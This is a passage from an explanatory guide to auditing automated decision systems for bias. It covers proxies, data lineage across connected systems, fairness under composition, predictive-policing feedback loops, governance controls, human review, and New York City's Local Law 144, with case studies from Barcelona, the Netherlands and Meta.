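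Researchers also disagree about what counterfactual fairness adds to simpler measures. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that any algorithm that satisfies counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, meaning it gives every group the same selection rate. In the insurance example, the adjusted premium depends only on aggressiveness, which is equally common in both groups, so both pay the same on average. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes that the two are equivalent.

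Some critics object to the idea of changing a person's race while keeping them the same person. Race affects where people live, how others treat them and what opportunities they have, often from birth. If the auditor changes all of this, the comparison is between two different lives and no longer isolates a single factor. If the auditor changes only some of it, someone has to decide which parts belong to race. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) makes the related point that the definition means little until someone chooses which alternative worlds to consider.

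This objection is serious for counterfactual fairness but less so for the ordinary paired test, if the auditor describes the result accurately. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that, strictly speaking, they had measured the effect of how a name sounds, not of race. An auditor can likewise report that a system rejected an application under one name and accepted it under another. Readers can understand that result without imagining a different life for the applicant, and it can be evidence of direct discrimination.

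### How a system can pass every paired test and still disadvantage a group

The lender described earlier deleted ethnicity from its records but kept postcodes, and it approved 43% of applicants from group B and 65% of everyone else. If an auditor added a line stating each applicant's ethnicity and the model ignored it, changing that line would never change a decision. There would be no changes to count in McNemar's test, but the 22-point gap in approval rates would remain.

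The auditor could change the postcode instead. If applicants from the north of the city got more approvals with a southern postcode, this would prove that the postcode was a decision factor. It would not prove that the lender had acted unlawfully, because the postcode, like distance in the Dutch student grant case, might also be relevant to the decision.

Changing one input at a time can also miss proxies that work together. Suppose a system refuses anyone who has at least two of three characteristics that are common in group B: a northern postcode, a degree from a certain college and a particular brand of phone. The system refuses an applicant with all three, and still does when the auditor changes any one of them. It approves the applicant only when the auditor changes two at once. A form with 20 inputs has 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, so the auditor needs some idea of which inputs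 to change together. Tests for proxies can suggest candidates, as can a group whose approval rate is unusually low.

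## Tracing data between connected systems

A test of one model covers only the part of a decision that the model makes. Other software may alter or discard an application before the model receives it, and staff or another system may change the result afterwards.

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications, 3,000 of them from group B. Before the model scores anyone, another program looks up each applicant's credit file by name and address. It fails to find files for 750 people in group B, perhaps because they moved recently or clerks spelled their names inconsistently. It also fails to find files for 250 other applicants. The lender automatically refuses all 1,000. The model then approves half of the remaining applicants in each group.

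| Step | Group B | Everyone else | Group B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 3,000 | 7,000 | 30% |
| Program found a credit file | 2,250 | 6,750 | 25% |
| Model approved the loan | 1,125 | 3,375 | 25% |

The model's own impact ratio is 1.00, but the lender approves 37.5% of group B and 48.2% of everyone else, a ratio of 0.78. Bias can also enter after the model runs. In the Dutch student grant case, much of the disparity arose when staff chose whom to check.

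### How to trace a decision

Galdon Clavell (2023), in *Checklist for AI Auditing*, written for the EU's data protection board, distinguishes the model from the system around it and from the whole process, which runs from the arrival of a case to the use of the decision. To trace that process, an auditor can take four steps:

1. List every system and every person that handles the case or supplies data for it, including spreadsheets and scores bought from other companies. Staff should demonstrate how they work, because official diagrams often leave out unofficial copies of data.
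2. Record each transfer and transformation. The auditor notes which fields moved, how many records left one system and arrived in the next, and what changed on the way, for example when a program merged two categories or filled in blank entries.
3. Follow sample cases from the source to the decision. Working backwards from the model's decisions would miss people who dropped out earlier, such as the 1,000 applicants without a credit file.
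4. Count each group at every step, as in the table above. A fall in a group's share shows the auditor where to look, although there may be a good reason for it.

This work depends on data lineage, the record of where a piece of data came from, what changed it and which systems used it. In an earlier example, a payslip showed €1,900 a month but the system received €19,000. Comparing the two figures reveals the error. With the figure's lineage, the auditor could also find that scanning software had misread the decimal point and that two other systems had received the same wrong figure.

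Several kinds of record make tracing possible:

| Record | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| A case number that all the systems share, or a table linking their different numbers | Follow one person from system to system |
| Transfer logs with dates, fields and totals | Find records that went missing |
| Past versions of the code, model and settings | Rerun a step as it worked at the time |
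| A copy of the inputs at the moment of decision | See what the model received, even if someone has since corrected the database |
| Logs of searches, filters and overrides by staff | Separate human choices from the software's results |
| A list of the people each step excluded | Compare them with the people who remained |

Organisations often keep the last two badly or not at all. Many systems save only the results of a search, so nobody can later compare the people it returned with the people it left out.

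### How small gaps add up

A person who must pass several stages has an overall chance of success equal to the chances at each stage multiplied together. The impact ratios multiply in the same way. In this example, 8,000 people from each group apply for jobs, and every stage selects 50% of group A and 45% of group B:

| Stage | Group A | Group B | Ratio at this stage | Ratio since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
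| Applied | 8,000 | 8,000 | | |
| Appeared in search results | 4,000 | 3,600 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Shortlisted | 2,000 | 1,620 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Hired | 1,000 | 729 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

The whole process fails the four-fifths rule even though each of its three stages passes comfortably. If a different organisation ran each stage, all three could publish audits showing no adverse impact.

Gaps can also cancel out. A ratio of 0.80 at one stage and 1.25 at the next gives an overall ratio of 1.00, so an auditor who looked only at the final result would miss the disadvantage at the earlier stage. The people who lost out at the earlier stage may not be the ones who benefited later.

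### The Barcelona Activa audit

In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) traced a recruitment process run by Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency. The agency matches registered jobseekers with vacancies, using search software from the vendor TalentClue. The data covered September 2017 to September 2022 and contained about 497,000 entries, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy.

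The process has seven stages, and the audit identified a gap in the evidence at each of them:

| Stage | Gap in the evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. An employer submits a vacancy | The agency has no written procedure for reviewing the employer's requirements |
| 2. The agency assigns the vacancy to an analyst | It has no means of comparing analysts' decisions |
| 3. The analyst chooses keywords and filters | Nobody records the keywords |
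| 4. TalentClue searches for candidates | The vendor does not disclose how it matches and ranks people, and nobody records which filters analysts use |
| 5. TalentClue returns a set of profiles | Nobody records who was left out |
| 6. The analyst draws up a shortlist | Nobody records the reasons |
| 7. The employer interviews and decides | The agency does not systematically collect the results |

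The available filters included sex and age. Without a log, the agency could not tell whether its analysts had ever used them to exclude anyone.

Overall, men and women fared about equally. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which works out at an impact ratio of about 0.93, and the difference was not statistically significant. But shortlisting rates differed for some kinds of vacancy:

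| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women were therefore at a disadvantage mainly in full-time and better-paid jobs. The gap was also wide among people aged 46 to 55, with shortlisting rates of 10.4% for women and 13.3% for men. In property and architecture, women made up 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted.

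Another gap appeared before shortlisting. The vacancies matched to women had an average minimum salary of €16,492, compared with €17,639 for those matched to men. Men's vacancies paid more in 15 of the 20 sectors, and the difference was statistically significant in 12, so sector does not fully explain the gap. An audit of shortlisting alone would have taken these matches as given.

The clearest sign of exclusion was that the data contained no one aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force. They may never have registered, searches or employers' requirements may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them while preparing the dataset. Comparing shortlisting rates would not have revealed the problem, because a group with no candidates has no shortlisting rate.

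Some of the findings are much weaker than others. Gender was missing from 24.0% of records and country of origin from 14.5%, and the data contained nothing about candidates' skills or experience. Only 285 entries concerned non-binary candidates. About 10 of these (3.51%) were shortlisted, compared with 11.89% of entries for men. The agency forwarded none of the 285 to employers, but it forwarded only about 0.5% of entries even for Spanish candidates. At that rate, it would have forwarded one or two of the 285, so zero is not surprising.

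The figures for people from outside the EU are hard to interpret. The paper gives the group's size as 242 and the share forwarded to employers as 0.077%, but even one person would be about 0.4% of the group.

The significance tests also treat each entry as separate, although one person can appear in many, so more of the gaps may be due to chance than the test results indicate. The main results combine five years in which the shortlisting gap between men and women fell from about 6.5 percentage points to less than 1.3, so they may describe the early years better than 2022. The finding of near parity in hiring is also uncertain, because the agency did not systematically collect employers' decisions.

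Galdón-Clavell could not separate the effects of the candidate pool, TalentClue's software and the analysts' choices. If the agency had saved each search and its results, an auditor could have rerun a sample with different keywords to see whether more women appeared.

### When fair parts make an unfair whole

The stages in the hiring example each had a small gap, but systems that are completely fair on their own can also produce an unfair result together. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, proved this mathematically. They mainly use a definition called individual fairness, under which people who are similar for the purpose of a task must have similar chances of the favourable result. In symbols,

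|*p*ᵤ − *p*ᵥ| ≤ *D*(*u*, *v*),

where *p*ᵤ and *p*ᵥ are the chances of persons *u* and *v*, and *D*(*u*, *v*) measures how much they differ in ways that matter for the task. If they are equally qualified for a job, *D* is 0 and their chances must be equal.

Suppose two advertisers compete for one advert space on a website. An employer bids 50% of the time, whether the visitor is a man or an equally qualified woman. A seller of household goods bids 60% of the time for the woman and 20% of the time for the man, because she is more likely to buy. If both advertisers bid, the seller wins.

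The woman sees the job advert only when the employer bids and the seller does not, so her chance is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 20%. The man's chance is 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 40%. The employer treated them identically and the seller had a commercial reason to treat them differently, yet the woman is half as likely as the man to see the advert.

Dwork and Ilvento proved that for any two tasks for which people differ, and any rule for choosing between competing bids, there is a pair of systems that are individually fair but unfair in combination. Not every combination is unfair, and components that look unfair can even produce a fair result together. Testing components separately therefore does not show whether the combination is fair.

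One remedy is for the website to choose an advertiser at random and let only that advertiser decide whether to bid. If each advertiser were equally likely to be chosen, the man and woman would each see the job advert 25% of the time. But the space would be empty more often, which would cost the website money. The woman would see some advert 55% of the time instead of 80%, and the man 35% instead of 60%.

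Correcting the gap between men and women can also hide a gap within one of those groups. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are qualified for a job. Forty of the women are new mothers, and the seller always outbids the employer to reach them. The employer's advert reaches half of everyone else, or 50 men and 30 women. After noticing the gap, the employer bids more for women and reaches 50 of the 60 who are not new mothers. The totals are now equal, but no new mother sees the advert. The employer may not be allowed to collect the parenthood data that would reveal this.

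Combining fair decisions causes a different problem when people need only one success in several attempts, as with loans or university places. Suppose everyone in group B has a 75% chance of getting each loan. In group A, half the people have a 50% chance and half have a 100% chance, so the average is also 75%. If everyone applies to two lenders that decide independently, 93.75% of group B but only 87.5% of group A get at least one loan. Dwork and Ilvento treat this gap partly as a technicality, since a second application helps the weaker half of group A and harms nobody. An auditor should still decide whether the outcome that matters is one lender's decision or getting a loan at all.

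### Job adverts and the rulings against Meta

Galdón-Clavell summarises experiments that found the same pattern in real advertising. In 2015, Amit Datta and colleagues found that women saw fewer adverts for high-paying jobs. In 2019, Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker reported that an advert for careers in science and technology reached fewer women than men, although its targeting was gender-neutral. Dwork and Ilvento attribute that result to strong demand from other advertisers for the attention of certain groups.

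The platform's own optimisation, which decides who sees each advert, is another possible cause besides competition. In 2021, Basileal Imana and colleagues showed that it can reproduce the gender divisions between occupations, whatever targeting the advertiser chooses.

The campaign group Global Witness later tested job adverts on Facebook in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa. According to a CNN report carried by KVIA, Facebook showed adverts for mechanics mostly to men and adverts for preschool teachers mostly to women. The findings led to complaints in the Netherlands and France.

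On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta had indirectly discriminated by sex in showing job adverts to Dutch Facebook users (MediaLaws, *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*). The complainants could succeed without identifying the algorithm's decision factors because Meta had failed to show that the algorithm did not discriminate. The institute told Meta to revise the algorithm and thought Meta should have monitored and adjusted it (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*).

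France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, also found indirect sex discrimination on 10 October 2025, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). A fuller version of the story on LexisNexis adds that the watchdog recommended that Meta take steps to make job adverts non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report back. Meta said it disagreed and was considering its options.

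An employer cannot easily tell whether a platform showed its job advert to fewer women than men, because it knows who applied but not who saw the advert. If few women apply, the employer's hiring model may treat them exactly like the men and still recommend few women. To trace the gap, an auditor needs the platform's figures on how many men and women saw the advert, or must place test adverts and compare who sees them.

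### A risk flag that spreads

Bias can also spread when one system reuses another's output as if it were a fact. From November 2013 to February 2020, the Dutch tax authority kept a database of fraud warnings called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV). It recorded proven fraud, unproven suspicions and requests for information from other public bodies. It contained more than 540,000 warnings about over 270,000 people, according to *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022), the decision in which the data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) fined the finance minister €3.7 million.

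The tax authority used these warnings to assess tax returns and benefit claims, build risk models and decide whether to fine people who owed money. It automatically refused some people payment plans because they were on the list. When investigators cleared someone, staff often failed to record this, so the suspicion remained.

The tax authority's research, cited in the decision, found examples of staff treating personal characteristics as signs of fraud. Instructions for selecting tax investigations mentioned foreign nationalities, including Turkish and Moroccan. Other indicators were donations to mosques and large deductions for medicines claimed by people whose surnames ended in "-ić".

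A warning used as an ordinary input can act as a proxy for a trait such as nationality. Suppose 1% of group A and 3% of group B are on a warning list. A program that refuses a payment plan to everyone on the list will refuse group B three times as often, but a paired test that changes only nationality would show no bias. The auditor has to trace the warning back to the person or rule that created it.

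The auditor should also trace data forwards to see whether corrections reach every copy. For example, they could take 100 people whom investigators had cleared and check whether each later system still listed them as suspects. This would have been difficult with FSV because staff regularly exported parts of the database for colleagues without access to search, and the logs were too poor for the tax authority to know how people used those copies.

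The organisation also shared information with outside bodies such as municipalities and the police. An investigation by the accounting firm PwC found 536 such cases, according to Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022), a letter to parliament from the junior finance minister. Four emails contained exports covering 11,211 citizen numbers in total. A later inquiry found no effects on people at the organisations that received the information, but could not rule out further disclosures.

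### Feedback loops

In a feedback loop, a system's decisions shape the data it learns from next. The standard example is predictive policing, which uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. Police find crime only where they go, and the crimes they find are added to the records.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac studied this in 2016, using a published algorithm from the makers of PredPol, a US policing product. They gave it police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* reports that some areas had 200 times as many drug arrests as others. Lum and Isaac compared the predictions with an estimate, based on public health data, of where drug users lived. According to The Markup (2021), the algorithm would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods, although it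 does not use data on race. When the researchers simulated the additional crimes that patrols would discover, the algorithm kept sending police back to the same places.

This was a simulation, not a study of predictions that any police force had used. According to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol also objected that it does not predict drug crime, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. The experiment therefore shows how a loop can arise, but not how much harm the product caused.

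Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained the mechanism with a simple model. One officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each in B. Every day the officer draws a ball at random, visits the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime there, he or she adds another ball of the same colour.

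If both districts have the same crime rate, the long-run split of visits still need not be even, because it depends on the initial records and on luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final split is equally likely. If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, the officer eventually spends almost every day in B. The proof concerns the very long run, and with rates this close the drift would be extremely slow. The drift is faster when the rates differ more or when the system discards old records.

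Crimes reported by residents reduce the problem because they do not depend on where the officer goes. Suppose the true crime rates are 10% in A and 20% in the other area, so a third of visits should go to A. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the formula in the paper gives A about 27% of visits. With discovered crimes alone, A's share would fall towards zero.

Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the data without changing the model. The more often police visit a district, the smaller the share of crimes discovered there that should enter the training data. Suppose police spend 900 days in district A and 100 in district B, and the true crime rate is the same in both, so that they discover a crime on 10% of days in each. They discover 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Keeping a random 10% of A's records and 90% of B's leaves about nine from each, which correctly reflects the equal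 rates.

A simulation modeled 1,000 days of patrols using data on Oakland's two districts with the most recorded incidents. The busier district should have received 56.7% of visits, but when the data included only crimes discovered by police, it ended up receiving all the visits. With the correction, its share settled around 56.7%. The correction assumes that both discovered and reported crimes reflect the true crime rates. If residents of one district are less willing to call the police, the correction may not work.

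The correction also depends on data lineage, which here means knowing where police went each day and whether each record came from a patrol or a resident. The same applies to fraud investigations and loans. An auditor should ask what share of the new training data exists only because the system selected those cases, and whether the organisation also checks some cases at random.

### What can block a trace

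The most common obstacle is that nobody kept the necessary records. Logging new cases will not recover the keywords that a Barcelona analyst typed in 2018. Better logs also create a privacy risk because they contain personal data. Part of the tax authority's fine was for keeping data too long. An organisation therefore has to decide in advance which records an audit will need, how long to keep them and who may see them.

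Trade secrecy can hide a stage completely, as TalentClue's matching did. The auditor can still treat that stage as a black box and compare the people who enter with the people who leave, provided the deployer can export both lists. (Contracts can require a vendor to provide such data, as discussed under governance controls.)

The law may also prevent an auditor from linking records held by different organisations. This protects people, because a file tracking them through every system could become another FSV. A statistics office can sometimes do the linking, as in the Dutch student grant case. Alternatively, each organisation can calculate the impact ratio for its own stage, and the auditor can multiply the results. This works only if everyone who leaves one stage enters the next and all the organisations define the groups in the same way.

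A complete trace can show the auditor how much each stage contributes to a disparity, but it may not settle which organisation has a duty to fix it. In the hiring example with three ratios of 0.90, correcting any one stage would raise the overall ratio from 0.73 to 0.81, just above the threshold. Each organisation could say that its own stage passes and that the others should change.

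## Governance controls and audits required by law

Governance controls are the rules and procedures meant to prevent, detect or correct faults. An auditor may find the stage where a disparity arises, but whether anyone fixes it depends on these controls, as does whether anyone would have noticed it without the auditor.

The Dutch probation service shows what can happen when these controls are weak. In 2018 it began using OxRec, a formula that estimates a suspect's or convicted person's risk of reoffending. Staff apply it about 43,500 times a year, and sentencing judges receive the results. The service's software had never applied the formula correctly, according to the Dutch justice inspectorate's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("High-risk use of algorithms"). Dutch News' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reports that the service had swapped the formulas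 for suspects and convicted people, mishandled drug use and left out serious psychological problems. Using simulations, the inspectors estimated that a correct version would have put about 21% of people in a different risk category, usually a higher one.

The service had too few software tests to catch the mistake, which went unnoticed for about seven years. The formula was public, so hidden reasoning was not to blame.

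When nobody can list a system's decision factors, an auditor can check the controls to find out whether the organisation would notice, stop and correct a biased decision. The auditor cannot conclude from this check whether the decisions are biased, because a careless organisation may still happen to have a fair model.

### Controls on paper and controls that work

Most organisations can produce a policy, so the auditor has to find out whether anyone follows it and whether following it would make any difference.

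| Control | What the organisation can show | How to test whether it works |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A list of the systems it uses | Search invoices and watch staff at work for systems missing from the list |
| Named owner | A name in a policy | Ask when the owner last delayed or stopped a release |
| Approval and change rules | A procedure and signed forms | Check a sample of changes against the procedure |
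| Logs | A policy on what to record | Pick past decisions and try to reconstruct them |
| Monitoring | A dashboard with alert thresholds | Feed it altered data that should cause an alert |
| Human review | Instructions that staff may overrule the system | Give reviewers cases with known errors |
| Complaints | A form or telephone line | Submit test complaints and follow them |
| Vendor contract | A clause granting audit rights | Ask the vendor for the data it promised |

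An inventory of AI systems comes first, because nobody will audit a system that is missing from it. In 2024 only 5% of the AI systems that Dutch central government reported using were in its public register, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024). New York City relies on its agencies to report their own tools, a practice that state auditors criticised in September 2026 (Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026)). The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools, but that figure does not show how many are missing. Organisations may also overlook AI features inside ordinary office software. If an auditor finds 25 systems in use in a few departments and only 15 of them are in the inventory, the auditor has good reason to suspect that it omits systems in other departments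 too.

An AI system's owner needs the authority to stop it. At the probation service, no single person or committee was responsible for the algorithms, and knowledge about them was scattered across three organisations. Even when a system has an owner, its developers may not know what the owner wants. The National Audit Office's *How to audit artificial intelligence models* warns that developers often focus on improving a numerical measure of performance and neglect fairness.

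A monitoring threshold can raise false alarms and miss real disparities. Suppose a lender sets an alert for any month in which group B's impact ratio falls below 0.8, and each month 450 people from group A and 50 from group B apply. If every applicant has a 50% chance of approval, random variation alone will trigger the alert about one month in twelve. If the true approval rates are 50% for group A and 37.5% for group B, a ratio of 0.75, there will be no alert in more than a third of months. Combining several months of figures would reduce both kinds of error. The auditor should also read what staff wrote after each alert, since people who see many false alarms may stop investigating them.

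A complaints procedure is of little use if nobody investigates the complaints. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that OxRec's score for a person's neighbourhood could act as a proxy for ethnicity. The probation service answered that the formula did not ask about ethnicity, but, as shown earlier, that does not rule out discrimination by proxy. It also said that the neighbourhood score changed the estimated risk by only 0 to 2 percentage points on average. Such a small effect weakens the case for using the score, because Dutch equality rules allow a likely proxy for race only if, among other conditions, it makes the predictions substantially better. The inspectors found that in the five years after the warning the service took no steps to measure or reduce possible discrimination.

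Contracts matter most when a vendor runs the system. In *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, Cunningham and Witt (2026) advise employers to require transparency, help with audits and notice of changes. A bias audit benefits from more specific clauses that let the deployer's auditor submit test cases, export records of everyone the system assessed (including the people it left out) and rerun old versions of the system. The auditor should ask whether the deployer has ever used these rights. If not, a trial request may show that the vendor does not keep the data.

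### Testing a sample of 25 changes

Suppose a lender's policy requires a bias test, a written result and a decision by a named manager before a new version of its model goes live. The lender released 400 versions last year, and the auditor picks 25 at random from the software's release log. Picking from the folder of approval forms would miss releases that skipped the procedure altogether.

| What the auditor finds | Changes |
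|---|---|
| Test, written result and decision, all before release | 20 |
| Test and written result before release, but decision afterwards | 2 |
| Staff remember a test but have no written result | 1 |
| No test | 2 |

Five of the 25 sampled changes, or 20%, are exceptions. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 41%, so the lender probably broke its own policy for between 27 and 163 of the 400 versions. A sample with no exceptions would not have proved that the control always worked. If 10% of all changes had an exception, a sample of 25 would include none of them about 7% of the time.

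The exceptions show that the lender released versions of the model without knowing whether they were biased. They do not show that any version was biased, but the auditor cannot rely on the procedure to have caught a problem. The lender should now run the missing tests on saved copies of those versions, with the applications each version was used to assess, and reopen decisions if the results show bias. The auditor also looks for a common cause. If all five exceptions were urgent fixes by one team, the auditor next checks every urgent fix that team made.

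The 20 changes that followed the procedure also need review. Suppose four of them had an impact ratio below the lender's limit of 0.8, and the manager approved all four without giving a reason. The paperwork would be complete, but the control would not have stopped any of those four changes. Rerunning a few of the tests would also show whether the recorded results are accurate.

### The public auditors' guide

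In 2020, the national audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK published a joint guide to auditing machine learning in government, which they updated in 2023. The Bundesrechnungshof's *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* describes it as the first internationally agreed guide of its kind.

Much of this work does not require expertise in machine learning. *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, Beckstrom's summary of the guide, suggests asking whether the agency had a clear goal for the system and whether anyone can maintain the model after the outside consultants leave. Other checks need more skill, such as confirming that developers did not test a model on its training data, which would overstate its performance.

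The Office of the Auditor General of Norway's *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI* turns the guide and a similar Dutch framework into a list of questions. Several concern the controls described above: who owns the system, who authorises changes, how often staff check its performance, and whether the supplier has agreed to keep logs and control access. Auditors rate each answer low (0), medium (0.5) or high (1) and calculate a percentage for each principle.

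A percentage score makes systems easy to compare but can hide a serious failure. The framework has six questions on equal treatment, and the last is whether the data and model cause discrimination. An agency rated high on the first five and low on the last would score 83%, so readers need the individual ratings as well as the total.

### Nine Dutch government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit developed its framework in 2021 and then used it to examine nine algorithms the Dutch government was using. It chose a mix of simple and complex algorithms, partly for their effect on citizens and the risk of irresponsible use. Three met all the basic requirements, according to the court's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) and its news release, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022).

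| User and purpose | Result | Main problems reported |
|---|---|---|
| Police: forecasting where and when incidents are likely | Failed | No check for bias |
| National Office for Identity Data: assessing passport photographs | Failed | Could not verify the results itself; no agreement with the supplier on responsibilities |
| Migration directorate: checking whether a foreign national has already registered | Failed | No agreement with the supplier on responsibilities |
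| Netherlands Enterprise Agency: Covid support for businesses | Failed | Weak IT controls |
| Tax authority's benefits department: housing benefit | Failed | Weak IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank: state pensions | Failed | Weak IT controls |
| Driver testing office: medical fitness to drive | Passed | |
| Judicial collection agency: matching traffic fines to vehicles | Passed | |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency: checking benefit payments | Passed | |

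Six of the nine organisations did not know which members of staff had access to the algorithm and its data. This is a problem for auditing as well as security, because someone with unrecorded access could change a cut-off or a data field, and an auditor would struggle to find out who had done it.

An organization can fail these controls without any finding that its system discriminates. In the passport case, the Court warned of possible discrimination because the identity office had no means of its own to check whether the software rejected good photographs of darker-skinned people more often. The Court had not measured unequal results.

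The weaknesses also occurred in systems that people could understand. The Netherlands Court of Audit had reported in *Understanding algorithms* (2021) that the government algorithms it examined were not black boxes.

The Court also noted that switching off an algorithm has risks. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. An organisation that wants to be able to stop a biased system therefore needs a workable alternative. The same problem arose with OxRec. The justice inspectors thought the service should suspend it if the errors could not be corrected soon, but the service warned that this would seriously disrupt its work. The service has since stopped using OxRec.

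### Whether human review corrects bias

Organisations often defend a system by saying that a person makes the final decision, as the Swedish benefits agency did. This defence depends on people correcting the system's bias, and evidence from real systems gives little support for that. In cases described earlier, doctors did little to correct the biased health scores, Dutch student grant staff widened the disparity, and Amsterdam's caseworkers had biases of their own.

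The probation service had sensible reasons for combining people and algorithms. It wanted to make its staff's judgements more systematic and reduce their unconscious bias, and its training material stated that they could depart from OxRec's result. But other parts of the process encouraged them to agree with it:

- Staff who disagreed with OxRec had to give reasons.
- An internal training podcast told them that their own judgement was no more reliable than tossing a coin.
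- The software showed them OxRec's result immediately before asking for their final assessment.
- It did not show them which factors had contributed most to the result.

In 2023 and 2024, staff chose the same risk category as OxRec in 78% of cases. The inspectors could not tell whether staff would have reached different conclusions without it. High agreement might mean that staff defer to the software, or that both are usually right. Some of the five employees the inspectors interviewed said they gave OxRec as much weight as their own assessment, or let it settle doubtful cases. Others said they could disagree with it and still had to justify their conclusions in full. An earlier university study found that OxRec was the strongest influence on staff's assessments of violent reoffending, but was not decisive for their overall judgements.

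An auditor can get a clearer answer with an experiment. Suppose a lender finds 100 old applications that its model wrongly recommended refusing, 50 from each group. One set of loan officers reviews them without the recommendation, and a similar set reviews them with it.

| Good applications refused | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Officers who did not see the recommendation | 10 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
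| Officers who saw the recommendation | 20 of 50 | 35 of 50 |

Seeing the recommendation made officers refuse more good applicants from both groups, especially group B. The officers still corrected 30 of the model's 50 mistakes in group A and 15 of 50 in group B. The model made the same number of mistakes in each group in this sample, so the officers introduced the disparity. An auditor who only counted how often staff overrule the model would miss this. The auditor should mix the cases the model got wrong with ones it got right, because officers will behave differently if they know that every recommendation is wrong.

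### New York City's Local Law 144

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing the world's first law requiring bias audits of some commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, an employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" in the city unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

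If the tool selects people, the auditor must calculate the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If the tool scores people, the auditor must calculate the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The auditor then calculates each group's impact ratio from these rates. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool that falls below the four-fifths threshold is still legal under it. The law also does not require employers to test for bias by age or disability.

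The median can be far from the employer's actual cutoff. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and 500 of each score above the median. The published impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 200, and 140 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 60 / 140, or 0.43.

#### Why a missing audit need not be a violation

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes how 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, as a jobseeker might. Only 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Among the 267 employers that had vacancies in the city at the time, only 14 had posted an audit.

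The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, an employer that gives a hiring tool's score a weight of 40%, and the interview and CV 30% each, needs an audit. An employer that uses the same tool but gives the interview 40%, and the score and CV 30% each, does not need one, although an applicant could not tell the two employers apart.

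An employer without a published audit might not use a tool the law covers, might have decided that its tool is exempt, or might have posted the audit on a page nobody could find. It might also be using a covered tool unlawfully because it has never heard of the law, has not yet found an auditor, or has chosen to keep a bad result private. The researchers call this "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that visibly comply but cannot tell how many are breaking the law. When the researchers contacted employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

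Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits, because a low impact ratio on a public website could help someone bring a discrimination claim that costs much more than the fine, which can reach $1,500 per violation per day. Auditors interviewed for a related study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This could help explain why only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8.

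#### What 116 published audits contained

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. The 44 reports they found contained 116 audits, each covering one tool and position. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. None of these low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone. Chance could account for some of the low ratios, since each audit compares many groups and some may be small.

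The data behind the ratios was a bigger problem. Auditors may pool records from several employers and jobs, which can hide a gap between groups, as the pymetrics study showed. A published audit may therefore include little or none of the employer's own data. If there are too few real records, auditors may use "test data" instead. One audit used scores from a random number generator, which tend to produce similar results for every group, however biased the real tool is.

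In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, and *x* applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate must lie between

*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

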